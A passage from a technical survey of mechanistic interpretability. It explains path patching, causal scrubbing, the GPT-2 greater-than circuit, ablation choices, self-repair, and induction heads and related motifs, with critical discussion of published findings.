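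Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the stream. Its output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x occurs four times, once for each path, so one can give every path its own copy:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

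A hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. Those paths receive the original prompt, and all others receive a different one. If f₁ ignores what f₀ writes, for instance, then changing x₃ alone should leave the output as it was. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure the average change in the output, which they call the average unexplained effect, and compare it with the effect of changing the prompt on every path:

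proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect) / (average total effect)

One patching experiment tested the standard account of induction in a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. In that account, an induction head in the second layer relies on a previous-token head in the first to find the token it should copy. The model's attention patterns supported this, showing one previous-token head and two induction heads. But when only the paths in the account carried the original text, they explained just 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect on the loss, the model's prediction error.

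Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised this to 48.6 per cent, and letting the induction heads match several recent tokens raised it to 55.2. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then looked at which words the patched model predicted worse, and concluded that one of the induction heads also raises the probability of words that tend to recur, whatever came before them. Adding paths for this "parroting" raised the figure to 73.5 per cent. Though not wrong, the original account left out most of what these heads do, and attention patterns alone would not have shown how much.

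### The whole circuit: sufficiency and necessity

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the whole circuit is sufficient, which is the faithfulness test from the previous section. Ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores both tests with the faithfulness ratio, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on its own, and the model without it scores 0. The paper calls the second score completeness, but this is a much weaker requirement than Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, which covers every subset of the circuit.

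In the toy model with redundant heads, the circuit {A} passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test, because B maintains the output when A is gone. The necessity test catches the missing backup here, but it does not always do so. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a model that decides by majority vote among identical components. If there are five such heads, any three of them form a circuit that passes both tests. The three outvote the other two, so the answer is right when only they are clean and wrong when only they are corrupted. Yet this circuit leaves out two heads that contribute exactly as much as the others. Neither test detects idle components in a circuit, either. The entire model would pass both, so the scores mean little without the size of the circuit.

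Neither test checks what the components do, so the scores would not change if researchers found the right heads but misdescribed the information each one passes on. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) also tests the description. Researchers write the supposed algorithm as a small graph and match each step to a component of the model. They then exchange activations between inputs wherever the algorithm implies that this should not affect the behaviour.

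Suppose a model receives three numbers and determines whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and the third number is irrelevant. If so, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. An ordinary circuit test would leave A's activation unchanged, but causal scrubbing makes this swap. Causal scrubbing also takes B's activation from a third input where the second number is greater than 3, and feeds random inputs to everything the hypothesis treats as unimportant. It makes all these replacements in one run, working back from the output to the input. If the hypothesis is accurate, the model should perform about as well as before.

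Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They proposed that two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that nothing closes before it opens. The model kept 88 per cent of its performance when they added a description of how the first two heads compute their result, 84 per cent when they instead added one for the third head, and 72 per cent when they added both. The most detailed test combined activations from up to 51 inputs. In a small language model, a simple account of induction preserved 35 per cent of performance and a refined one preserved 86 per cent. That experiment used text on which induction often helps, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from path patching.

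Causal scrubbing can still pass a false description, because it cannot distinguish between two properties that always coincide in the dataset. In the sentences about Mary and John, the repeated name is always the subject of the last clause, so the test would pass the description "this head detects subjects" even if the head detects repetition. The test is also hard to apply when few inputs share the property in question.

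Few researchers have adopted the method. In a later review, Buck Shlegeris, one of its developers, said this was because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he attributed to the explanations being unimpressive. The results helped persuade his team to give up interpretability research. A commenter replied that the explanations of small models trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under the test. A low score on a real language model is harder to interpret, because a description that preserves 72 per cent may be slightly wrong in many places or badly wrong in one.

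### A worked case: the greater-than circuit

The indirect-object circuit leaves the MLPs out. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied the greater-than task, in which MLPs do most of the work. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", for example, GPT-2 small should give a two-digit number above 32. The prompts use 120 nouns, centuries from the 12th to the 18th, and start years from 02 to 98. If YY is the start year, the main metric is

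probability difference = (total probability of years after YY) − (total probability of years up to and including YY)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and the intact model averages 0.817 over 10,000 prompts. Hanna, Liu and Variengien made the corrupted prompts by changing the last two digits of the start year to "01". If the original start year ends in 32, a component that normally favours years after 32 will then favour years after 01, including many wrong answers.

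They worked back from the output with path patching. They patched the direct connection from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs to the logits, which identified MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 and head 9.1. An MLP at the last position cannot read information from earlier positions, so some head has to bring the start year there. They then patched the connections into the MLPs and found that MLP 9 relies on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. These seven heads and four MLPs make up the main circuit. Two of the heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the indirect-object circuit.

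The heads attend to the start year and write a signal that favours that same year. The MLPs turn it into a preference for later years. Path patching also separates what each MLP contributes directly from what it contributes by way of later MLPs:

| Component | Fall in performance when its direct connection to the logits is patched | Fall when its connections through later MLPs are patched | Effect on the scores of output years |
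|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% | No clear preference for later years |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% | Raises years after the start year |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% | Raises years after the start year |
| MLP 11 | not given | none possible | Raises roughly the next 50 years |

In the sufficiency test, only the connections in the circuit carried information from the clean prompt, and everything else received the "01" prompt. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, nearly nine-tenths of the original. The necessity test reversed this assignment, and the difference fell to −36.6 per cent. The model now gave more probability to wrong years than to right ones, so the rest of the network could not make up for the circuit. The figure is well below zero because the "01" prompt supplies a different start year as well as removing information.

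In the main sufficiency test, the seven heads receive all their inputs from the clean prompt, so the test covers only the second half of the computation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien also traced these heads' values back to the start year, through MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. This longer circuit scored 71.5 per cent, almost as much as the shorter one, but the seven heads' queries still came from the clean prompt.

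It is less clear how the MLPs make the comparison. Most of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons have almost no effect when patched one at a time. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because a neuron always changes the logits of the output years in the same proportions, and only the strength varies. The ten most important neurons together compute a rough version. The inputs to the MLPs represent the years in order, but the model may not use this ordering to compare them, since removing the dimensions that show it hardly changed performance.

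The circuit also works on some other prompts. With only its edges intact, the model recovered 98.8 per cent of its performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", and 88.9 per cent on price ranges. On rising sequences of numbers it recovered 67.8 per cent, and adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3 per cent. But the same circuit was active for "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where the model wrongly predicted later years. The evidence supports the claim that these components favour larger numbers in certain contexts, but not the broader claim that GPT-2 understands which of two years comes first.

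### How much depends on the contrast prompt

Ferrando and Voita object that this result depends on the choice of "01". They traced the important connections in individual runs, a method that needs no contrast prompt. The heads from the greater-than circuit were just as important when the start year was "01" as when it was later. They find this unsurprising, since the model still has to rule out "00". Those heads were less important when the start year was "00". Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile and its results subjective.

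The finding shows less than this, because a head that writes information about the start year will be active for both "32" and "01" but will write something different in each case. Patching measures the effect of that difference, which can be large even when the head is equally active on both prompts, so the two results don't contradict each other.

A further problem with the "00" comparison is that the tokeniser treats "1700" as a single token rather than as "17" and "00", which is why Hanna, Liu and Variengien excluded that year. A prompt that forces the split is unlike ordinary text, and one that keeps the single token has no separate two-digit year for the heads to attend to. Either could make the heads less important, whether or not the model still has to compare years. For the same reason, the model is very unlikely to predict "00" after "17". When the start year is "01", almost every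 normal two-digit answer is correct, so the prompt requires very little comparison.

The objection is right in a more limited sense. The "01" prompt still requires a later year, so patching with it cannot find components that detect this requirement and work the same way for every start year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien also noticed that one head in the circuit attends less to "01" than to other start years. Patching the heads' queries and keys lowers performance by 15 per cent, even though the heads only need to attend to the same position. Repeating the test with several other start years would show which parts of the circuit depend on how the model treats "01". The circuit explains how the output changes when the start year changes to "01", and claims about it should say so.

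### The choice of replacement value

Even after fixing the prompts, researchers have to choose between zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation, which inserts the component's activation from another input. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) adds optimal ablation, which uses learned constants.

Redwood Research argue for resampling because researchers usually claim that a component carries no relevant information, not that the model would work equally well without it. Resampling also uses an activation from another input, which the model really produces, whereas zero or the mean of many activations may be a value that never occurs. Resampling is not always better, however. ACDC found the correct circuits in the previous section's two transformers compiled from known programs when it used zero ablation, but not when it used corrupted activations.

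The effect of patching a head can depend on what replaces its input, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show with GPT-2 small. When the model reads "The organization estimates that 50-", or the same phrase with another number, the next token is a number with a probability of 88.1 per cent. This fell to 82.5 per cent when head 5.6 received an input corrupted by random noise, but stayed at 88.0 when it received the same phrase with a different number. For head 6.1, the figures were 83.9 and 88.3 per cent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suspect that both heads help the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number, which noise disrupts but another number does not. A researcher should therefore include these heads when looking for everything involved in the prediction, but leave them out when looking only for heads that track the size of the number.

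Zhang and Nanda compared ways of corrupting the prompt and likewise found that the choice of method can change the interpretation. They recommend replacing a key word with a similar one rather than adding random noise to its embedding, because noise may put the model into states it does not normally enter. Heimersheim and Nanda cite Zhang and Nanda's finding that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than an influential earlier study used.

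*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that different ablations may lead to different circuits for the same model and task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* therefore treats the ablation as part of what one evaluates, specifying which activations to replace and where the new values come from. This makes results comparable, but it does not establish which ablation is right. If a circuit passes under only one ablation, the safest conclusion is that the components outside the circuit do not supply the particular information that this ablation removes.

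### Self-repair and negative heads

When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers, other heads changed their behaviour, which violates ablation's assumption that the rest of the model carries on as before. The backup heads took over, and the negative name movers suppressed the right name less strongly. One of them, head 10.7, even began to promote it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

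Self-repair usually seems partial. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, who called it the Hydra effect in 2023, found that later components made up for about 70 per cent of a lost contribution. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. That drop is still detectable, but a method with a fixed cut-off could miss the head.

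Path patching directly to the logits prevents later heads from compensating, because it changes what a head writes to the output while keeping all later heads frozen. This method identified the name movers, even though removing them afterwards seemed to have little effect on the model. Path patching measures what a head contributes in a normal run, while ablation measures the effect of removing it. Finding the backup heads requires removing the main heads as a group and then searching again.

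Negative heads, which reduce the logit difference, can make an incomplete circuit look faithful. Suppose three heads each add 2 to the logit difference and a fourth subtracts 2, for a total of 4. A circuit with just two of the positive heads also scores 4, so it looks perfectly faithful even though it omits half of the heads involved. Measuring KL divergence instead can help, because it penalises any departure from the model's output, whether for better or worse, though it also registers changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda call the problem unsolved.

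### Averages and rare failures

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score compares the model's average logit difference with the circuit's, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the model's logit difference is always 3, and the circuit gives 6 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half, the averages agree even though the circuit is off by 3 on every prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by measuring the discrepancy on each input before averaging.

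Such an average can still hide a large error on a few inputs. An error of 10 on one prompt in a hundred adds only 0.1 to the mean. An error that large may mean that the model handles those prompts by a different mechanism. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest studying them separately, and reporting the maximum error where rare failures matter.

Their own induction experiment shows how much the result can depend on the subset. Before they added the parroting paths, their hypothesis missed about a quarter of the effect on text where induction helps (0.219 unexplained, against a baseline of 0.907). It missed more than half on text where it helps to copy any earlier word (0.777 against 1.444), which indicated that the hypothesis lacked those paths.

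A random sample may contain none of the inputs on which a circuit fails, so it makes sense to search for them. Researchers can rank prompts by the gap between circuit and model, or write new prompts on which the explanation predicts the model will make mistakes, as Wang and colleagues did by mentioning "Mary" twice. Redwood Research propose having an adversary make the explanation more specific in whatever way most changes the scrubbed model's performance. This should reveal whether the explanation leaves out an important mechanism, such as a head that suppresses the answer. These searches can't prove a circuit correct, because that would require testing every possible input.

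### Formal tests and models that are easier to check

Researchers usually use their own judgement to decide what score makes a circuit faithful or minimal. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns these judgements into statistical tests of how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far that behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. The paper applies the tests to six published circuits, including synthetic ones. The circuit for completing Python docstrings passed the test for minimality. For two of the circuits, however, removing 20 per cent of the edges made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

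When a circuit in an ordinary language model fails a test, either the circuit or the test could be at fault. Models with known circuits help researchers tell which. These include the compiled transformers mentioned above and the small model that Mueller and colleagues trained for their benchmark, and discovery methods made mistakes on both. Such models are probably easier to analyse than real ones, because their circuits were designed to be clean and may lack the redundancy and self-repair that cause trouble elsewhere. A method that fails on them therefore deserves little trust, but one that succeeds may still fail on GPT-2.

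Another approach is to train language models whose circuits are easier to find. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this by forcing most of a model's weights to zero during training, so each component connects to few others. On a set of simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. The circuits could perform the tasks on their own, and ablating their few nodes severely impaired the model. More accurate circuits were always possible, but they needed more edges, so even in these models a circuit's size depends on how accurate it has to be.

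In sparse models, researchers can also test a proposed circuit by examining individual weights instead of patching whole components. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones such as Pythia-70m. If the weights along a proposed path do what the circuit requires, that is evidence for the circuit that doesn't depend on a contrast prompt or a replacement value.

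A circuit found in a sparse model may not exist in the dense models that people use. To connect the two, the 2025 study trains a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using linear maps called bridges to convert each model's activations into the other's. The two models then share representations closely enough that a mixture of their layers still predicts text well. Researchers can therefore carry an intervention over from the sparse model to the dense one, but they would still need to test each circuit in the dense model.

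## Motifs: induction and other mechanisms that recur

A circuit test covers one model and one dataset. Calling a mechanism a motif means claiming that the same type of mechanism also occurs in other heads, tasks or models. Induction is the standard example. Elhage and colleagues worked out how it operates by analyzing the weights of a model with two attention layers and no MLPs.

### How induction works

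Take the sequence A B C A. B followed A the first time, so B is a reasonable guess for the next token. Two heads in different layers produce this guess:

1. A previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies what it finds there. At B's position, the residual stream now contains both "this is B" and "the token before was A", in different subspaces.
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer computes its query from the current token, A. It computes its keys from the subspace in which the previous-token head wrote, so the key at B's position encodes A. Query and key match.
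3. The induction head therefore attends to B, and its output-value part copies B to the last position, which raises B's logit.

If the match scores 5 and each of the other three positions scores 0, softmax gives B's position e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98 per cent of the attention. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token of the text and does very little.

The mathematics follows from the attention formula in the first section. Let e(A) be the embedding of token A, and OV₁ the output-value matrix of the previous-token head. Leaving out position information and all other heads, the stream at B's position is

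x(2) = e(B) + e(A) · OV₁

When the induction head compares this with the stream at the second A, one term of its attention score is e(A) · QK · OV₁ᵀ · e(A)ᵀ. For any position i and any earlier position j, with t for the token at a position, the same term is

composed score(i, j) = e(tᵢ) · [QK · OV₁ᵀ] · e(tⱼ₋₁)ᵀ

The matrix in brackets compares the current token with the token before position j. If it gives high scores to identical tokens, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Elhage and colleagues write this term as Id ⊗ A^(h₋₁) ⊗ W, where Id leaves the query's information in place, A^(h₋₁) moves the key's information forward one position through the previous-token head, and W compares the two.

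This is K-composition, in which an earlier head's output changes a later head's keys. In Q-composition it changes the queries, and in V-composition the values. One can estimate the strength of K-composition from the weights alone, as

‖QK · OV₁ᵀ‖ / (‖QK‖ · ‖OV₁‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Elhage and colleagues subtract the value expected for random matrices, since even two unrelated heads overlap a little.

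A single attention layer cannot perform induction. A head's score for position j depends on the residual stream at j, which contains no information about the token at j − 1 unless an earlier head has copied it there.

### Scores for finding induction heads

It is much harder to work out the mechanism from the weights in models with MLPs, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two kinds of behaviour on random tokens. The tokens are random because, on ordinary text, a head could look like an induction head merely by copying any earlier word that might plausibly come next.

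The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one, measured on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. The copying score measures how much the head directly raises the logit of the token it attends to, compared with the other tokens in the sample. It ranges from −1, if the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, if it raises only that of the attended token. An induction head scores well on both. In small attention-only models, both scores correlated well with corresponding measures computed from the weights.

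In a comment published with the paper, Redwood Research tested how well this description fits two-layer attention-only models. They replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attention to exactly the previous token recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, attention to exact matches, or to the first token when there were none, recovered about 65 per cent. Adding matches of two tokens in a row (A B C ... A B, then C) recovered another 10 percentage points. The textbook description of the induction head leaves out part of what it does even in a tiny model, as the path-patching results in the previous section also suggested.

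### The change early in training

Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it receives more text. They measured this as

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

averaged over many texts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token, so a more negative score means more in-context learning.

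"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference between the loss at position 50 and the loss at position 500 grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the correct token is about 1.5 times as probable at the later position. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never went through this change.

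The models' errors changed too. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A mechanism that copies what followed a word's previous occurrence should cause this mistake.

Two things that develop together need not cause each other, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head blends the key at every position with the one before it:

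k(j) → s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

For each head, the model learns a number s between 0 and 1. Smearing the keys provides the shift that otherwise needs a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with smeared keys did go through the change, and two-layer models with them went through it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence comes from ablating heads in the small models. In the models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The reported ablations set a head's output to zero but froze the attention patterns of later heads. This isolates what a head contributes through its output but hides the role of previous-token heads, which mainly affect where the induction heads attend.

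Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads do some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium", which seems generous. They had no ablations for these models and only 14 or 15 snapshots of each one's training. They also name a plausible alternative, that models may learn to compose heads in general during the period when induction heads form. Other composed mechanisms could then form at the same time, and large models have more heads available for them. The in-context learning score is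 also a problem, because it was about the same for two-layer models as for the largest one. Large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score leaves out because it starts at token 50.

Later theory has explained more about how induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal task and a modified transformer architecture. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the model's parameters, and found that only three of these dimensions account for how an induction head emerges. The time until it emerges grows with the square of the context length. These results do not establish how much large models rely on induction heads once they have them.

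### Copying words instead of tokens

Copying one token at a time works poorly for translation because the next token in one language often has no counterpart in the other. For example, the French "pommes de terre" and the English "potatoes" split into different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of head, which copies whole words or names. They call these concept induction heads and studied them in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7b.

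They searched for these heads with activation patching. The clean prompt contains random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The random tokens then appear again, followed by "w". In the corrupted prompt, other tokens replace the first half. Feucht and colleagues patch a head's clean output into the corrupted run at the last random token, just before "w", and measure the effect on "ax" one position later:

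concept copying = average of [P(second token, head patched) − P(second token, corrupted)]

A head that copies only the next token would promote "w" at that point. A head that makes "ax" more likely has probably carried information about the whole word. The search for token induction heads uses random tokens instead of words and measures the probability of the first token.

Few heads ranked among the highest on both measures, and the scores were uncorrelated. When "windowpane" is about to be repeated, token heads attend to the first token of its earlier occurrence, "window", while concept heads attend to the last, "ane", where models usually store information about the whole word. Concept heads don't simply copy several tokens at once. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the words with random tokens, the largest effect of any head on the second token was at most a third as large as it was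 with words.

Ablation further distinguished concept heads from token heads. The model received ten words, then a parallel list of their translations, synonyms or antonyms, or the same words again. In Llama-2-7b, ablating concept heads impaired translation, synonyms and antonyms but not literal copying. Ablating token heads prevented the model from copying random tokens, but it could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy English words after either ablation, since either kind of head can do it. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased a passage it would otherwise have repeated word for word.

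Token heads and concept heads are not always clearly separated. Ablating token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b, and the separation was weaker for single-token words. Some heads attend both to the next token and to the end of the word. In OLMo-2-7b, several concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so concept heads may develop from token heads, though Pythia showed this pattern less clearly.

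Feucht and colleagues conclude that token induction heads are vital for verbatim copying but that concept heads may matter more broadly for in-context learning. This weakens the earlier argument about large models, because a test on random tokens cannot detect a head that copies only meaningful words. But Olsson and colleagues measure the fall in loss over a long text, while Feucht and colleagues measure accuracy on specific tasks after ablating heads, so a head could matter a great deal for translation lists and still contribute little to the average prediction. Few-shot tasks may also depend on function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate.

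### What makes two mechanisms one motif

One could group mechanisms by their input–output behaviour, by their wiring, or by the algorithm they implement. All three criteria give the same classification for the textbook induction head, but different classifications in less standard cases.

GPT-2 offers one such case. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that it also performs induction by Q-composition. At the second A, an earlier head attends to the first A and copies its position, say 1, to the current position. The induction head uses this in its query, moves it forward by one, and attends to position 2. If p(1) is the embedding of position 1 and OV₁ now belongs to this earlier head, the important term is

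p(1) · OV₁ · QK · p(j)ᵀ

which should be largest at j = 2. The model still predicts B, but it gets there by calculating an address instead of matching shifted tokens. The duplicate-token heads in the indirect-object circuit write similar information about where a name stood, although the induction heads in that circuit rely on previous-token heads.

This version is not available to every model. *Induction heads—illustrated* explains that some architectures use position information to compute attention but never put it into the values, so a head cannot move it to another token. Such models might reconstruct positions in some other way, but the guide's author knew of no evidence that they form this kind of induction head.

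The two versions count as one motif if motifs are defined by behaviour, and as two if they are defined by wiring. If motifs are defined by algorithm, the answer depends on how much detail the description includes. "Find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed" covers both versions, while "compare the current token with each previous token" covers only K-composition. The detail matters for predicting the effects of interventions, because removing the previous-token information at B's position should break the K-composition version and leave the other intact.

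Behaviour is also an unreliable criterion because it depends on the test prompts. Olsson and colleagues give three examples from their 40-layer model, all of which satisfy their definition of an induction head:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score | What it does in other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 | Repeats names and phrases |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 | Attends to the word that comes next in another language |
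| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 | Finds an earlier line of the same type |

The pattern-matching head was tested on prompts in which each line paired a month or colour with an animal or fruit, followed by a number for that type of pair. After "January bird:", the head attended mainly to lines that paired a month with an animal, such as "April frog", even when another line also contained a bird. Across similar problems, about 65 per cent of its attention from the colons went to lines of the correct type. On random tokens, it would look like an ordinary copying head.

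Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads match on similarity, completing A* B* ... A with B, where A* and B* resemble A and B. Literal copying is then the special case in which the most similar item is identical. Alternatively, a head may copy literally when it reads token embeddings directly, and do something more abstract when earlier layers have already given, say, an English word and its French translation similar representations. The head itself would then work the same way in both cases, but the larger mechanism would include different earlier components. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer these heads, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

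Whether concept induction heads fit the induction algorithm also depends on the unit. They fit if "what came next" can be a word, but on random tokens they may do nothing that resembles induction. We cannot tell from their attention patterns and copying scores which earlier heads supply their keys, so they may not be connected to earlier heads in the standard way.

The most useful criterion for grouping heads into a motif is the algorithm they implement, provided that researchers specify what counts as a match and what unit the head copies. Differences in wiring then distinguish variants of the motif. On this view, token induction by K-composition and by Q-composition are two variants of one motif, and concept heads probably belong to it too, though their wiring is still unknown. Testing heads on random tokens is a good way to find candidates, but it cannot establish what a head does on other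 inputs.

### Successor heads and copy suppression

Other motifs differ from induction in what a head attends to or what it writes. Successor heads respond to an item in an ordered series by promoting the next one, such as "Tuesday" for "Monday" or "three" for "two". They differ from induction heads in their output-value matrix, which maps a token to the next item in the series instead of to itself. One can test this by passing the days of the week through the matrix and checking which tokens score highest.

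In copy suppression, a head finds an earlier occurrence of a token that the model is already about to predict, and lowers that token's score. The best-known example is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers write "Mary" at the last position. Head 10.7 can use this in its query, attend to the earlier "Mary" and lower the score of "Mary". This would explain part of the self-repair described in the previous section. When the name movers are removed, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less.

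Olsson and colleagues found something similar in their models with more than 16 layers, where a few heads matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores. Like induction heads, these heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, but they then make it less likely. Copy suppression searches with the predicted token instead of the current one, so the two mechanisms can attend to the same word for different reasons, and a score based only on output would group them together.

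### Skill paths: a motif as a chain

Most work on motifs starts with a recognisable attention head and then looks for the components that work with it. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to extract the whole mechanism automatically, as a set of linear chains of components. They study three skills in GPT-2 small, which are passing on the previous token, induction, and in-context learning from examples. An earlier version of the work, *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (2024), argues that the induction heads found in a particular circuit are only partial instances of the induction skill, since other inputs may reveal other heads.

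The method has three steps. First, it splits each layer into 29 components that add up exactly to the layer's output. These include each head, the MLP, and each head's effect through the MLP, plus correction terms because an MLP's response to a sum is not the sum of its responses. Second, it prunes the graph with an existing method, by default ACDC, on small batches of prompts instead of the whole dataset. Third, it repeats this for two altered versions of each prompt. One lacks the pattern that the skill needs, and the other contains only the last token. The score of a path is

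skill effect = (samples with the path in the original graph but in neither altered graph) / (all samples)

Paths above a threshold are counted as the skill's paths. For example, given "Generate a question with a", GPT-2 small predicts "question", the word that followed the earlier "a". The comparison should remove paths that would be active even without the repetition.

Chen and colleagues argue that advanced skills include simpler ones. Their main evidence is that 74 per cent of the edges in the induction paths also occur in the previous-token paths, compared with 19 per cent for circuits from ACDC alone. The previous-token paths lie mostly in layers 0 to 2 and the induction paths in layers 0 to 6, though both also use the last layer.

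However, the 74 per cent is the share of induction edges that occur in the previous-token paths. If induction contains the previous-token skill, most previous-token edges should occur in the induction paths, which this figure does not measure. Another of their results counts against full inclusion. For the greater-than task, 68 per cent of the edges also belong to the previous-token paths, but only 13 per cent belong to the induction paths. If the induction paths contained all the previous-token edges, they would also contain at least 68 per cent of the greater-than edges.

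Their ablation test has a similar problem. Removing 500 random paths left the model's original answer intact for 18 to 30 per cent of samples, while removing the paths of any one skill left it intact for at most 8 per cent. But removing the paths for in-context learning changed the answer as often on previous-token samples as on in-context learning samples. The test therefore shows that the paths matter, but not that they belong to a particular skill. A better control would remove paths that occur just as often but also appear in the altered prompts.

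A chain may also be the wrong structure for describing induction. The induction head compares the current token, received through its query, with a shifted token, received through its key, and then copies a third piece of information through its value. A linear chain follows one of these inputs at a time, so it does not represent the comparison that defines induction. Chen and colleagues have a good reason to look beyond single edges, since ablating one edge at a time misses redundant causes. But describing the motif would require several joined paths, and the motif would have to be found in more than one model.

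### Motifs as frequent wiring patterns

Systems biologists use "motif" for a small wiring pattern that occurs more often in a network than chance would predict. This is a statistical property, and one can measure it without knowing what any part of the network does. Researchers count a pattern, count it again in many randomised networks, and compute

Z = (observed count − mean random count) / (standard deviation of the random counts)

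One well-known pattern is the feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B.

An informal analysis applied this method to 99 attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another during a single prediction. It compared each graph with 1,000 random graphs that kept the number of edges into and out of every node and were also meant to keep edges pointing from earlier to later layers. Feedforward loops were more common than expected by chance in all 99 graphs, with an average Z-score of 25.7.

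The random graphs probably did not work as described. The analysis also found that patterns with edges in both directions between two nodes were far rarer than chance, with average Z scores from −15 to −17. If every edge in the random graphs pointed to a later layer, those graphs would contain no such patterns, and the real graphs could not have fewer. The random graphs therefore probably contained some backward edges, which would inflate the result for feedforward loops. Three nodes that are all connected to each other always form a feedforward loop if edges only point forward, but if each edge can point either way, a quarter of the possible arrangements form a cycle instead. Part of the excess of feedforward loops may reflect only the order of a transformer's layers.

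The comparisons between graphs are also limited. Larger graphs had much larger Z scores, so the analysis rescaled each graph's scores before comparing them. The rescaled profiles were similar across types of task, and no two types resembled each other more than randomly grouped graphs did. The comparison between models used a single prompt, run on three models.

Even a sound count would not identify a mechanism. In the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the strongest loop connects the word "state" to features for it in the first two layers. Such a loop might combine evidence, or the model might represent the same concept twice. In another loop in that graph, the direct edge suppresses a later feature while the indirect path promotes it. Induction also forms a feedforward loop, because token embeddings reach the induction head both directly and through the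 previous-token head. But almost any pair of composed heads forms one too, since every head can read the embeddings. Telling these mechanisms apart requires knowing what each edge carries.

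## Routes: tracing the computation behind a single prediction

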